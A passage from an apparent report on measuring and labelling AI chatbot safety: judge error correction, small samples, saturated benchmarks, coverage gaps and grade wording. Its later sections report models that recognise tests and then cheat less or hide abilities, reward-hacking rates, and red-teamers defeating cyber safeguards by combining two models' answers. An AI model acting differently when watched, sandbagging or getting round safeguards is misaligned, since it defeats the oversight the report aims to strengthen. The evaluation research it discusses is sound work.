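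A rate per attempt can also understate the risk from a persistent user. On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against biological misuse, the chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra in one attempt was 2.9 percent. If every attempt had that chance independently, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be about 36 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker may learn from failures or may keep repeating a method that never works. Still, a label should say whether its percentage refers to one attempt or many.

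### When the judge makes mistakes

Testers can correct a score for a judge model's errors if they know two numbers about the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of truly safe answers that it correctly passes. If p is the true failure rate, then

reported rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first part counts real failures that the judge caught, and the second counts false alarms. Rearranging gives the correction:

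p = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A hypothetical judge correctly flags 96 percent of unsafe answers (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 98 percent of safe ones (its specificity). A chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 50 of which are unsafe.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe answers | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Truly safe answers | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
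| Total | 247 | 9,753 | 10,000 |

The reported failure rate is 2.47 percent, nearly five times the true rate of 0.5 percent, and four in five flags are false alarms. Safe answers are so common that even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the few real failures do. With this judge, false alarms outnumber the failures it catches whenever the true rate is below about 2 percent.

The correction recovers the true rate: (0.0247 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.005. Testers have to estimate the judge's accuracy by comparing its decisions with those of human reviewers, who may disagree with each other. For the same reported rate, a specificity of 98.5 percent instead of 98 would imply a true rate of about 1.0 percent, and a specificity of 97.5 percent would give a rate slightly below zero. Testers would need human decisions on about 3,000 safe answers to know the specificity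 to within half a percentage point, so the number of human-checked answers can matter more than the number of prompts.

People could instead read only the flagged answers. In this example, they would read a manageable 247 answers and remove all 199 false alarms. They would still need to look for failures that the judge missed. If they checked 500 of the 9,753 answers that the judge passed and found no failures, the failure rate among all the passed answers could still be as high as 0.6 percent by the rule of three. That would be about 59 missed failures, more than the 48 they had confirmed.

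### Can AILuminate's sample support "Excellent"?

AILuminate combines these problems. Ghosh and colleagues grade each chatbot overall on all 12,000 prompts and separately on each hazard. Each hazard grade uses the same five tiers as the overall grade but is based on only 1,000 prompts.

The AILuminate paper gives two slightly different limits for "Excellent". Its table of grades allows up to 0.1 percent unsafe answers, while its text and the public MLCommons results page require less than 0.1 percent. For a single hazard, the table's limit allows a chatbot one unsafe answer in 1,000, while the stricter limit allows none.

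Neither version gives strong evidence that the true rate is within the limit. The next table leaves judge errors aside and assumes independent prompts.

| Unsafe answers | Upper 95% bound | Shows a rate below 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1,000 | 0.30% | No |
| 1 of 1,000 | 0.47% | No |
| 0 of 3,000 | just under 0.10% | Yes, barely |
| 6 of 12,000 | just under 0.10% | Yes, barely |
| 12 of 12,000 | 0.16% | No |

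Supporting an "Excellent" grade for one hazard would take about 3,000 prompts without an unsafe answer. The overall sample is large enough to support that grade, but only if the chatbot gives no more than 6 unsafe answers, about half of what the cut-off allows.

A hazard grade could easily depend on luck. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.2 percent, twice the limit, would still give no unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts about 14 percent of the time, and no more than one about 41 percent of the time. If it had that failure rate for every hazard, it would average one or two "Excellent" grades across the 12 hazards under the stricter wording and about five under the looser one. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit, would give at least one unsafe answer about 39 percent of the time and so miss "Excellent" under the stricter wording.

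The four lower grades also depend on chance, partly because testers have to estimate the reference rate too. That rate is the worse score of two small open models, each with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If the reference gives 20 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts on one hazard and a chatbot gives 10, the ratio is 0.5, which earns "Very Good". But the ratio's 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 1.06 if the two sets of results are independent, and most of that range would be graded "Good". Using the same prompts for both could narrow the interval.

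Judge errors add to this uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues give no figure in the text for their judges' high false-alarm rate. They keep secret exactly which models they use as judges and how they combine them, so that developers can't use the judges to get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. This is a good reason to hide the judges' design, but it seems a weaker reason to withhold their overall error rates, which outsiders need to correct a score.

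Scoring the reference system with the same judges cancels only part of the error. Suppose the invented judge from the previous example scores a chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent and a reference system with a true rate of 2 percent. The true ratio is 0.25, so the chatbot should get "Very Good", but the judge would report rates of 2.47 and 3.88 percent, a ratio of 0.64, and the chatbot would get only "Good". A chatbot that fails on 8 percent of prompts has a true ratio of 4 and should get "Poor", but its reported ratio would be about 2.5, so it would get "Fair". False alarms push every ratio towards 1, so they can make good systems look worse and bad systems look better.

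The limit for "Excellent" doesn't depend on the reference system's score because it is absolute. With the invented judge, even a chatbot that never gave an unsafe answer would have about 2 percent of its answers marked unsafe. The judge would need to pass at least 99.9 percent of safe answers for that chatbot's expected score to fall within the limit. A small sample can make the top hazard grade too easy to earn, while false alarms can make it almost impossible. Outsiders can't tell which problem is larger without the judge's error rates.

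### Plain sentences for each result

A reader who sees only a count may ignore it or take it as praise, so the sentences below also explain what each count means. They are suggestions that have not been tested in an experiment. The judge and repeated-run examples are the invented ones from above.

| Result | Sentence for a non-expert reader |
|---|---|
| 3 unsafe answers to 100 prompts | "The chatbot gave 3 unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests. This was a small test, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 in 100 to more than 8 in 100." |
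| 30 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts | "The chatbot gave unsafe answers to about 3 in 100 harmful requests. The true rate for similar requests is probably between 2 and 4 in 100." |
| 300 unsafe answers to 10,000 prompts | "The chatbot gave unsafe answers to about 3 in 100 harmful requests. The test was large, so this figure is unlikely to be far off for similar requests." |
| No unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts | "The chatbot gave no unsafe answers to 1,000 harmful requests. It could still fail on up to about 3 in 1,000 similar requests." |
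| 25 scenarios, 40 runs each | "Testers tried 25 situations, 40 times each. The result is a much better guide to those situations than to new ones." |
| Claude Opus 5.5 on reward hacking | "The agent cheated in about 4 in 100 runs, averaged over 25 situations. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 8 in 100." |
| 247 flags in 10,000 answers | "An AI judge marked 247 of 10,000 answers as unsafe, but most of these were false alarms. The testers estimate that about 50 were really unsafe." |
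| "Excellent" on one AILuminate hazard | "The chatbot met the limit of 1 unsafe answer in 1,000 in this test. The test was too small to show that it would keep meeting it." |

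## Saturated tests: when nearly every model scores well

A safety test is saturated when nearly every model scores close to the maximum. A high score on such a test may still be good evidence that a model rarely fails on similar requests, but it can't show that the model is safer than its competitors, even if the test is large and carefully judged.

### A ranking without a difference

Suppose two chatbots each answer 1,000 harmful requests. The first gives 4 unsafe answers and the second gives 6, so a ranking places the first higher, with 99.6 percent to the second's 99.4. The 95% intervals for their rates of unsafe answers largely overlap, at about 0.1 to 1.0 percent and 0.2 to 1.3 percent. If two equally safe chatbots gave ten unsafe answers between them, the split would be 6 to 4 or more uneven about three times in four by chance alone.

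Using the same prompts for both chatbots wouldn't make the ranking reliable. In the case that best supports the ranking, the second chatbot failed on the same 4 prompts as the first and on 2 others. If two equally safe chatbots differed on only 2 prompts, both differences would favor the same chatbot half the time.

The test produced too few failures to show which chatbot is safer. Suppose a harder test of the same size produced 200 and 300 unsafe answers. The ratio would be the same, but the 10-point gap would have an interval of about 6 to 14 percentage points, so the first chatbot would clearly be safer on those requests. On the easy test, distinguishing a 0.2-point gap from chance would take about 10,000 prompts per chatbot.

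Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks two models whose scores are nearly tied. In the company's consumer app, the older Claude Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 99.54 percent of harmful requests and Fable 5.1 to 99.53 percent, with margins of error of 0.07 and 0.08 points. The table prints 99.54 in bold as the best score and underlines 99.53. Without the app's built-in safety instructions, Fable 5 scored 96.94 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 94.67 percent, a gap well outside the margins of error. The instructions raised both scores close to the maximum, where the test could no longer separate the models.

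### Why nearly every model might score well

When nearly every model scores well on a safety test, the models may have become safer, or the test may be so easy that unsafe models pass it too. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) treats saturation as neutral in itself, because top scores on a valid test can mean that models have mastered the task. Suppose 95 percent of safe chatbots would pass a test. If only 5 percent of unsafe ones would, a pass multiplies the odds that a chatbot is safe by 19. If 90 percent of unsafe ones would, a pass multiplies them by only 1.06. Where most chatbots are safe, nearly all of them pass either test, so readers can't tell from the pass rate alone which kind of test they are looking at.

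Training a model on the test can also raise its score. Some system cards include a contamination disclosure. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes this as a developer's acknowledgement that it accidentally trained a model on test material. Such a model may behave differently when a user words a request differently from the test.

Marking errors can also distort scores. If a judge model overlooks most unsafe answers, every score moves towards 100 percent. Errors in the answer key instead keep good models from reaching 100 percent. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. The official answer was incorrect or physically impossible for 16 of them. A model that got all the physics right would score about 84 percent on the 99 questions,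 and a perfect score would suggest that a model had seen the answer key.

These causes can occur together, and graders need different checks for each.

| Possible cause | What a grader could check |
|---|---|
| Models really are safer | Do they also do well on new, harder requests of the same kind? |
| The test is too easy | Do models with known safety problems pass it too? |
| Developers trained on the test | Do scores fall on newly written prompts of equal difficulty? |
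| The judge or answer key is faulty | Do human experts disagree with the marks, including the passes? |

### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-only benchmarks, most of them from major AI developers' reports. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score achieved. They call it stagnated when those scores are indistinguishable but well below any plausible maximum, because better models' scores may still differ.

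Their saturation index compares the best score with the fifth best:

index = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error of the gap)²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. To keep huge benchmarks from dominating, the researchers calculate the standard error as if a test had √n items instead of n. If the chatbots with 4 and 6 failures were first and fifth on a leaderboard, the index would be 0.99, which counts as "very high".

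By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more). That count is only a rough guide. With the full 1,000 prompts in the formula, the index for the two chatbots would drop to 0.67, or "moderate". When the researchers made the same change for their whole sample, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18 percent stayed in the same category out of five. The 0.7 cut-off, by contrast, lowers the count, because any index above about 0.02 already means that the first and fifth models are indistinguishable by the usual 95 percent standard. The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near a ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

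Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old, though the age trend on its own could be due to chance. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula used to measure saturation. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than others of similar age. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were not clearly less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks with private questions were not clearly less saturated than those with public questions either, but the sample included only four private ones, too few to draw a conclusion.

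Most tests in the sample measure knowledge, reasoning and coding. Only a few, such as AIR-Bench and TruthfulQA, relate to safety, so the sample can't show what share of safety tests are saturated.

### Safety tests that developers have outgrown

Some developers have acknowledged the problem in their system cards. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 card that recent models were close to perfect on its standard test of requests for forbidden content, and that the test no longer gave a useful signal of small changes. The replacement test, Production Benchmarks, uses conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use. OpenAI explained in the GPT-5.5 Instant card that it built this test around cases its existing models did not yet handle ideally. It was still using the test for GPT-5.6.

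When a test measures a dangerous ability, saturation is a reason for more concern about the model, because a top score sets only a lower limit on what the model can do. In one of Anthropic's tests, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored within the range that the company associates with a higher level of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated and partly because its targets were simulated people.

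Tests of hacking ability have also become saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100 percent on one called Cybench. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic's card for the model as saying that current benchmarks could no longer track progress. Anthropic's September 2026 card relies on newer tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Anthropic also replaced a set of test conversations about influence operations, although it gave broader coverage as the reason, not saturation. The new set has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each, and partial help towards a harmful goal now counts as a failure. Stricter marking like this can lower scores even if the models haven't changed.

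### What a near-perfect score can hide

A model can answer almost every question correctly on one try and still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

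The ordinary score is the share of single tries that a model gets right. The strictest score estimates how often it would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each. If a model answers a question correctly on 5 of its 6 tries, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four tries are free of mistakes. If that is its only mistake in the family, its ordinary score there is still 96 percent, but its strictest score falls to 33 percent.

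| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Under the strict score, the gap between the first and last models in the table grows from 6.6 to 29.4 points. The margins of error also nearly triple, so the strict score separates these two models better, but by less than the larger gap suggests. It still can't reliably separate Gemini 4 Neon from GPT-6 Astra.

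Small changes in a question considerably affected whether models failed it. In most families where any of the top 12 models failed, all the failures were on just one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, but few failed the other three.

This exam measures accuracy rather than safety. Its failure rates don't apply to everyday use because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions and variants that at least one earlier model had answered wrong. People answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly, but nobody measured how they would do on all 16 tries. Safety testers could borrow the method by giving a chatbot each harmful request in four wordings, four times each, and reporting how often it stayed safe all 16 times. That would reflect a persistent user's experience better than a single try does.

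### Harder tests, retirement, dates and open-ended units

A harder test can separate models again, but comparisons with older models may be unfair. If a developer builds the test from prompts its current models failed, those models will score badly by design. A new model that is no safer overall could still score better, because some of the prompts it fails are not in the test. Graders can reduce this problem by marking the models that were used to build the test. Kelly and colleagues report that 16 of the 18 models they tested came out after they finished collecting questions.

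Retiring a saturated test removes a misleading ranking, and Akhtar and colleagues advise test designers to decide in advance when to do so. But an easy test can still catch an unusually bad model, so it seems better to keep it as a pass-or-fail check and stop publishing decimal scores. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) uses easy tests in a similar way, by looking for the hardest one on which a model makes no mistakes.

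Adding a date and a test version to a grade takes almost no effort. Dates matter most for relative grades such as AILuminate's. They also help when a test changes. Anthropic warns that routine updates have made its scores for earlier models differ from those in previous cards. But a parent may not know that ten months is a long time in AI. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), Stanford's AI Index found that tests meant to stay difficult for years were saturated within months. A "review by" date would probably help non-experts more than the test date alone.

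Graders can report results in units that have no maximum. "One failure in 250 requests" and "one in 2,500" are easier to tell apart than 99.6 and 99.96 percent, although measuring them takes just as many tests. Graders can also report how much effort attackers spent. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm working with Anthropic, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without finding a single method that defeated its cyber safeguards across many tasks. In four sessions, however, the testers did get a working attack by combining Fable 5.1's answers with a weaker model's. Few readers could judge whether 74 hours is a lot, and the answer depends on the attackers' skill.

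### How the EU rescaled its energy label

The European Union has already dealt with a crowded top grade on its energy label for household appliances. The label originally ran from A to G, but as products improved, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ instead of raising the requirements for the existing grades. From 2014, shops could no longer sell new refrigerators rated below A+, so A+ looked like an excellent grade but was the lowest one available.

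Buyers had some trouble with this scale. A study that CLASP (2013) commissioned in ten places across the EU found that most consumers understood the label but that there was much room for improvement. According to *Boosting uptake of new energy labels for more sustainable living*, a page from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the scale led buyers of A+ products to believe their appliance was top-rated when its rating was average or low.

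In March 2021, the EU returned to an A–G scale for refrigerators and several other products. It tightened the limits so that an A+++ refrigerator became a B, C or D, and planned to leave A empty at first to make room for better products. Before the change, Faure, Guetlein and Schleich tested it with 1,099 German households (*Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences*, 2021). Participants repeatedly made hypothetical choices between two refrigerators that showed the old label, the new one or both. The table shows how much more they would pay for the best class than for the worst one on offer, and the predicted market share of the best class at typical prices.

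| Label shown | Extra amount for the best class | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Old (A+++ against A+) | €331 | 37% |
| New (B against G) | €564 | 53% |
| Both | €331 | 37% |

The new label made a large difference, but only when it appeared alone. Faure and colleagues suggest that people who saw both the old and new labels may have dismissed the inconsistent information. A safety grader that rescales should therefore withdraw its old grades quickly, which is difficult once they have appeared in advertisements and news articles.

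The experiment can't show which feature of the new label caused the effect, because the letters were further apart and the worst refrigerators also changed from green to red. Buyers' willingness to pay more also doesn't show that they understood the energy savings better. The UK government's *Exploring the effect of energy labels on consumer shopping decisions* found that people reported understanding the A–G scale better than the figures in kilowatt-hours, so many may be judging the size of a difference by the letters alone.

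That is a serious risk for AI grades. The EU could spread refrigerators across more letters because it had measured real differences in their energy use. A saturated safety test finds no such differences between chatbots. If a grader gave a B to the chatbot with 4 failures and a G to the one with 6, the grades would make a difference due to chance look alarming. Rescaling makes sense only after a harder test has found real differences.

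Rescaling also has to be repeated. Faure and colleagues expected the EU to update its scale about every ten years, but Ethical Consumer soon found some appliances already in the A class, which was supposed to be empty. Graders of AI safety would need to rescale much more often, perhaps whenever a set share of models reaches the top grade.

### Telling readers that a test is saturated

The simplest warning is "most models pass this test", which should stop readers from treating a pass as a distinction. But "most" depends on which models the publisher counted, and "pass" can sound like a guarantee. Some readers may feel reassured about AI in general, while others may decide the test is worthless. The warning also leaves out the fact that a model that fails deserves extra suspicion.

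A fuller version of the label could read, "This chatbot was one of 18, out of 20 tested in November 2026, that gave safe answers to nearly all the harmful requests in this test. This result does not show that it is safer than the other 17." For one of the two that did worse, the label could read, "This chatbot was one of only two, out of 20 tested, that did not pass this basic test." A ranking could list models as tied when the test can't distinguish between them.

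If nobody knows why scores are so high, the grader could add: "The testers have not checked whether the chatbots are safe or the test is too easy." This is accurate, but it may make readers trust a good product too little, since Schneider and colleagues found that readers treat unknown quality much like poor quality. Running the check would be better than printing the warning, and trying the test on a few models with known safety problems may be enough to show that it is too easy.

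## Coverage gaps: what was never tested

Even a large, difficult and carefully judged test gives no direct evidence about the harms and situations it left out, and more prompts of the same kinds can't fix this. Suppose 80 percent of the harmful requests a chatbot receives are of kinds that a test covers, and the chatbot fails on 1 percent of those. Its overall failure rate is then

overall rate = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × (failure rate on the untested kinds)

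The failure rate on the untested kinds could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the overall rate could be anything from 0.8 to 20.8 percent. Testing a million more prompts of the covered kinds might confirm the 1 percent figure exactly, but it wouldn't narrow the overall range. If testers instead tried 100 representative prompts of the untested kinds and found no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate on those kinds at no more than about 3 percent and the overall rate at no more than about 1.4 percent.

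The wide range is a worst case, because results carry over to untested areas to some extent. A chatbot that refuses to help with poisons will probably refuse to help with explosives too. But its refusals are much weaker evidence of whether it flatters lonely users or leaks customers' addresses.

### What tests leave out

The simplest gap is a kind of harm that the benchmark doesn't test. AILuminate covers 12 kinds of hazard, and MLCommons warns on its results page that the benchmark tests only the hazards listed in its own standard.

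A test can also include a harm but leave out the conditions under which it occurs, such as other languages, long conversations, tools (access to a user's email, for example) or users who work hard to get around the safeguards. HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, has versions with the same name but very different conditions. Stanford AIMS Lab's page *HarmBench* reports results from a leaderboard that puts each request to the model directly, while the original evaluation applies 16 attack methods to the requests. A good score on the direct version is evidence about how a model responds to people who simply ask, but much weaker evidence about how it responds to determined attackers.

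The number of conditions to test also grows quickly. Twelve hazards in four languages, tested with both single questions and long conversations, make 96 combinations. AILuminate 1.0, which uses English prompts and one answer per exchange, would cover 12 of them.

Other gaps concern the product around the model. A test that leaves out an app's built-in safety instructions, which made a clear difference for Claude Fable 5.1, would understate the app's safety. A company that builds its own product on the same model might get a different result. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers have often seen only the finished model, shortly before release, and so could miss dangers from its earlier use inside the company. It adds that many risks depend on the developer's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every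 use and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is working towards becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but it seems right that testing a model with prompts cannot show whether anyone at the company reads the monitors' alerts.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026, along with a list of risks that it developed with industry partners. The list has five risk areas and gives 15 risk types as examples. The index currently tests four of those types and marks the other 11 as "future scope".

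| Risk area | Tested now | Future scope |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Offensive cyber | Malicious tool calls, extraction of safety policies |
| Data protection | None | Disclosure of personal information, disclosure of training data, model theft |
| Content | Self-harm, child safety, CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats) | Non-consensual sexual imagery |
| Human-AI interaction | None | Deception, dark patterns (manipulative design), sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) |
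| Bias | None | AI profiling, marginalization |

The index combines four public evaluations with one that Artificial Analysis built to check whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. It measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it complies with harmless requests in the same harm category. The score is a mean of the two rates, with more weight on refusals, because a model that refused everything would come first if only refusals counted.

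This is a sensible way to discourage overcautious models, but it can hide large differences. Suppose the score is an average in which refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 96 percent of harmful requests and answers 78 percent of harmless ones would score 90. So would a model that refuses 88 percent and answers 94 percent, though it complies with three times as many harmful requests. A buyer who worries mainly about misuse needs to see the two rates separately.

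The index tests proprietary models through their developers' services. It tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, on local machines without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block harmful requests or answers. Artificial Analysis wants to simulate what a motivated attacker could do, and an attacker who downloads a model can leave out the classifier. This seems fair for judging misuse, but a bank that runs the same model behind a good classifier may have a much safer product than the score suggests.

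The Safety Index doesn't test whether a chatbot manipulates children, reveals patients' records or treats job applicants unfairly. Someone who knows only the index's name could easily conclude that a high-scoring model is safe in general, and a parent, hospital or employer might take the score as evidence that these risks are low. The index's launch article also mentions recent incidents in which models pursued their goals so persistently that they caused harm, which refusal rates don't measure either. A model could refuse every request for help with a weapon and still delete a company's files to finish a harmless task.

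Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the index is narrow and explains why. It wanted to set a baseline with harms that nearly everyone condemns, that have no legitimate use, and that its partners considered most concerning. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because so much depends on context. These are good reasons for starting with the clearest cases, but they don't explain the omission of non-consensual sexual imagery and model theft, which few people would defend. Perhaps those tests are harder to build. The reasons also don't justify the index's broad name, which many people will see without ever seeing the table of risks.

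### When a test measures something else

A test can cover the right topic and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for how well a score supports the claim people base on it. "Safety" and "harmlessness" are constructs because nobody can measure them directly the way they can measure height.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) assessed how well AI benchmarks meet this standard. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed them down with a keyword search and an AI model, and had 29 experts review the 445 benchmarks that remained. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

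| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% of papers |
| Used a contested definition | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% of papers |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% of papers |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% of papers |

Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a term with a contested definition. One test of harmlessness might count medical advice as harmful and another might not, so the two can disagree about a chatbot without either containing a mistake.

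One of their examples shows how a test can fail to measure what it was meant to without anyone noticing. Some mathematics benchmarks reuse questions from an exam that students take without a calculator, so the exam's writers picked numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score on those questions wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Safety prompts could have a similar flaw if, for example, their writers always stated the harmful purpose openly.

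The review's percentages are less exact than they look, because when a second reviewer checked 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Only 8.1 percent of the benchmarks concerned alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend). The sample also left out tests that companies released without peer review, which may include many of the tests behind public grades.

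*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that go back to a 1955 paper on psychological tests. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same thing give similar results. Discriminant validity means that those tests agree less with tests of other things. Suppose three tests of resistance to misuse rank 20 chatbots in almost the same order, which is evidence of convergent validity. If ranking the chatbots by how often they refuse harmless requests gives the same order, the three tests may be measuring a general habit of refusing. The harmless requests in the Artificial Analysis index help catch this problem.

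### Models that recognize tests

Almost every safety test leaves out ordinary use. This gap matters more as models get better at telling a test from ordinary use. Many now write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test, and some then act differently. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that this awareness had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, and studied why such reasoning had increased in its recent models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) discusses the problem together with external validity, or whether a result holds outside the test. The company also monitors models during training and deployment and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour.

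Other developers' models show the same trend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing for policymakers, warns that models that suspect a test may present themselves as safer than they are, or hide their abilities in tests of dangerous skills. There is some evidence that models behave better when they think they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent of runs, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls these results very tentative, and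 they come from a single, artificial task.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. All six models they studied made worse decisions in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. They looked at long tasks in which an AI agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions. The effect of knowing a test's purpose may also explain peralice's result, because the added line revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour.

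The effect on a score is easy to calculate if we know how often a model suspects a test. Suppose a chatbot suspects one on 60 percent of the prompts, and fails on 1 percent of those and 5 percent of the others. Its score is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%

Suppose 60 percent of a test's prompts make a model suspect it is being tested, and it fails on 1 percent of those prompts and 5 percent of the rest. Its published failure rate would be 2.6 percent. If real users' requests never make it suspicious, it would fail on 5 percent of them, nearly twice the published rate. If the two failure rates were swapped, the published rate would be 3.4 percent and the real rate only 1 percent. Rankings can also be misleading, because a new model could overtake an old one partly by recognizing the test more often.

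More realistic tests should help. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI researchers imitated real use, and models suspected a test about as often as they did in production, unlike in traditional evaluations. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave a better estimate than previous production data in 8 of 11 cases, and a better one than a set of challenging prompts in all 4 cases. The number of cases is small, but the researchers compared their predictions with what later happened, which safety testers rarely do.

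Graders could also publish how often a model wrote that it suspected it was being tested. That figure would be a minimum, since a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

### Ways to show a gap

Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to acknowledge any aspects they excluded. A grade has room for only a shortened list of these exclusions.

The shortest way to show a coverage gap is to give the number of risks tested out of the total, such as "Tested for 4 of 15 risk types". This fits in a headline and shows that the test was partial. However, it looks like a score of 4 out of 15 and doesn't show which 4 risks were tested. It also gives every risk equal weight, so a biological weapon counts the same as a manipulative pop-up. A publisher could improve the fraction by deleting untested risks from the list.

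A grid with harms down the side and conditions across the top shows untested combinations as empty cells. Readers could see immediately, for example, that every test was in English. But a thorough grid may be mostly empty, like the one with 12 of 96 cells filled, and it would be hard to read on a phone. It may also make a candid publisher look careless beside a competitor that shows no grid, since readers tend not to treat missing information as a warning.

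An empty cell is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody ran the test, that the publisher withheld the result, or that the risk doesn't apply to the product. A written mark such as "not tested" removes the doubt. Chalkbeat's *Showing what's not there* (2023) describes how reporters comparing online schools in Colorado with ordinary ones ran into missing data. The state's analysts had flagged schools as "could not evaluate due to incomplete data", and the reporters used those flags as a shorthand for the missing data. A school with this flag has neither passed nor failed, and AI grades need a similar third status.

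An overall score depends on an assumption about the untested risks, even if the assumption is unstated. Suppose 15 risks matter equally, and a chatbot is tested on 4 of them and scores 90 out of 100 on each. Averaging only the tested risks gives 90, the same result as assuming a 90 on the other 11. Counting the untested risks as zero gives 24, which penalizes the chatbot for tests the grader didn't run. The true average could be anywhere from 24 to 97, so the most accurate wording is probably "90 on the 4 risks tested".

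In *Where's My Data?*, Song and Szafir (2018) studied how people react to missing values in charts. They showed 303 Americans line and bar charts of tweets per minute over an hour, with up to 30 percent of the values missing. Some charts left the missing values out. Others filled them in with estimates, marked by colours, outlines or error bars. Participants answered questions such as which half-hour had more tweets, and rated the quality of the data from 1 to 7. The table shows some of the bar-chart results for the half-hour question.

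| Missing values | Perceived data quality | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3.60 | 76% |
| Filled in, with dashed outlines | 4.32 | 75% |
| Filled in, in a different colour | 4.71 | 83% |
| Filled in, with error bars | 4.82 | 81% |

People rated data quality lower when they could see gaps, which seems roughly the right reaction to incomplete evidence on a safety label. Filling the gaps is more worrying, because a plausible estimate can make patchy data look better than it is. Song and Szafir noticed that error bars joined to the line in line charts might keep perceived quality high even as more data went missing, although they wanted further tests. Filling gaps with zeros also misled people. On the same question with line charts, 71 percent of answers were correct with zeros, compared with 81 percent with estimates based on neighbouring values.

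These findings apply only partly to safety grades. Song and Szafir removed values at random, while graders choose what to test and may avoid whatever is hardest to measure. Readers can also estimate a missing tweet count well from the counts for the minutes before and after it, but they can learn little about a chatbot's bias from its refusals to answer questions about weapons. An experiment with real safety labels would need to test whether readers take an empty cell as a pass, a fail or neither.

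### Who writes the list of harms

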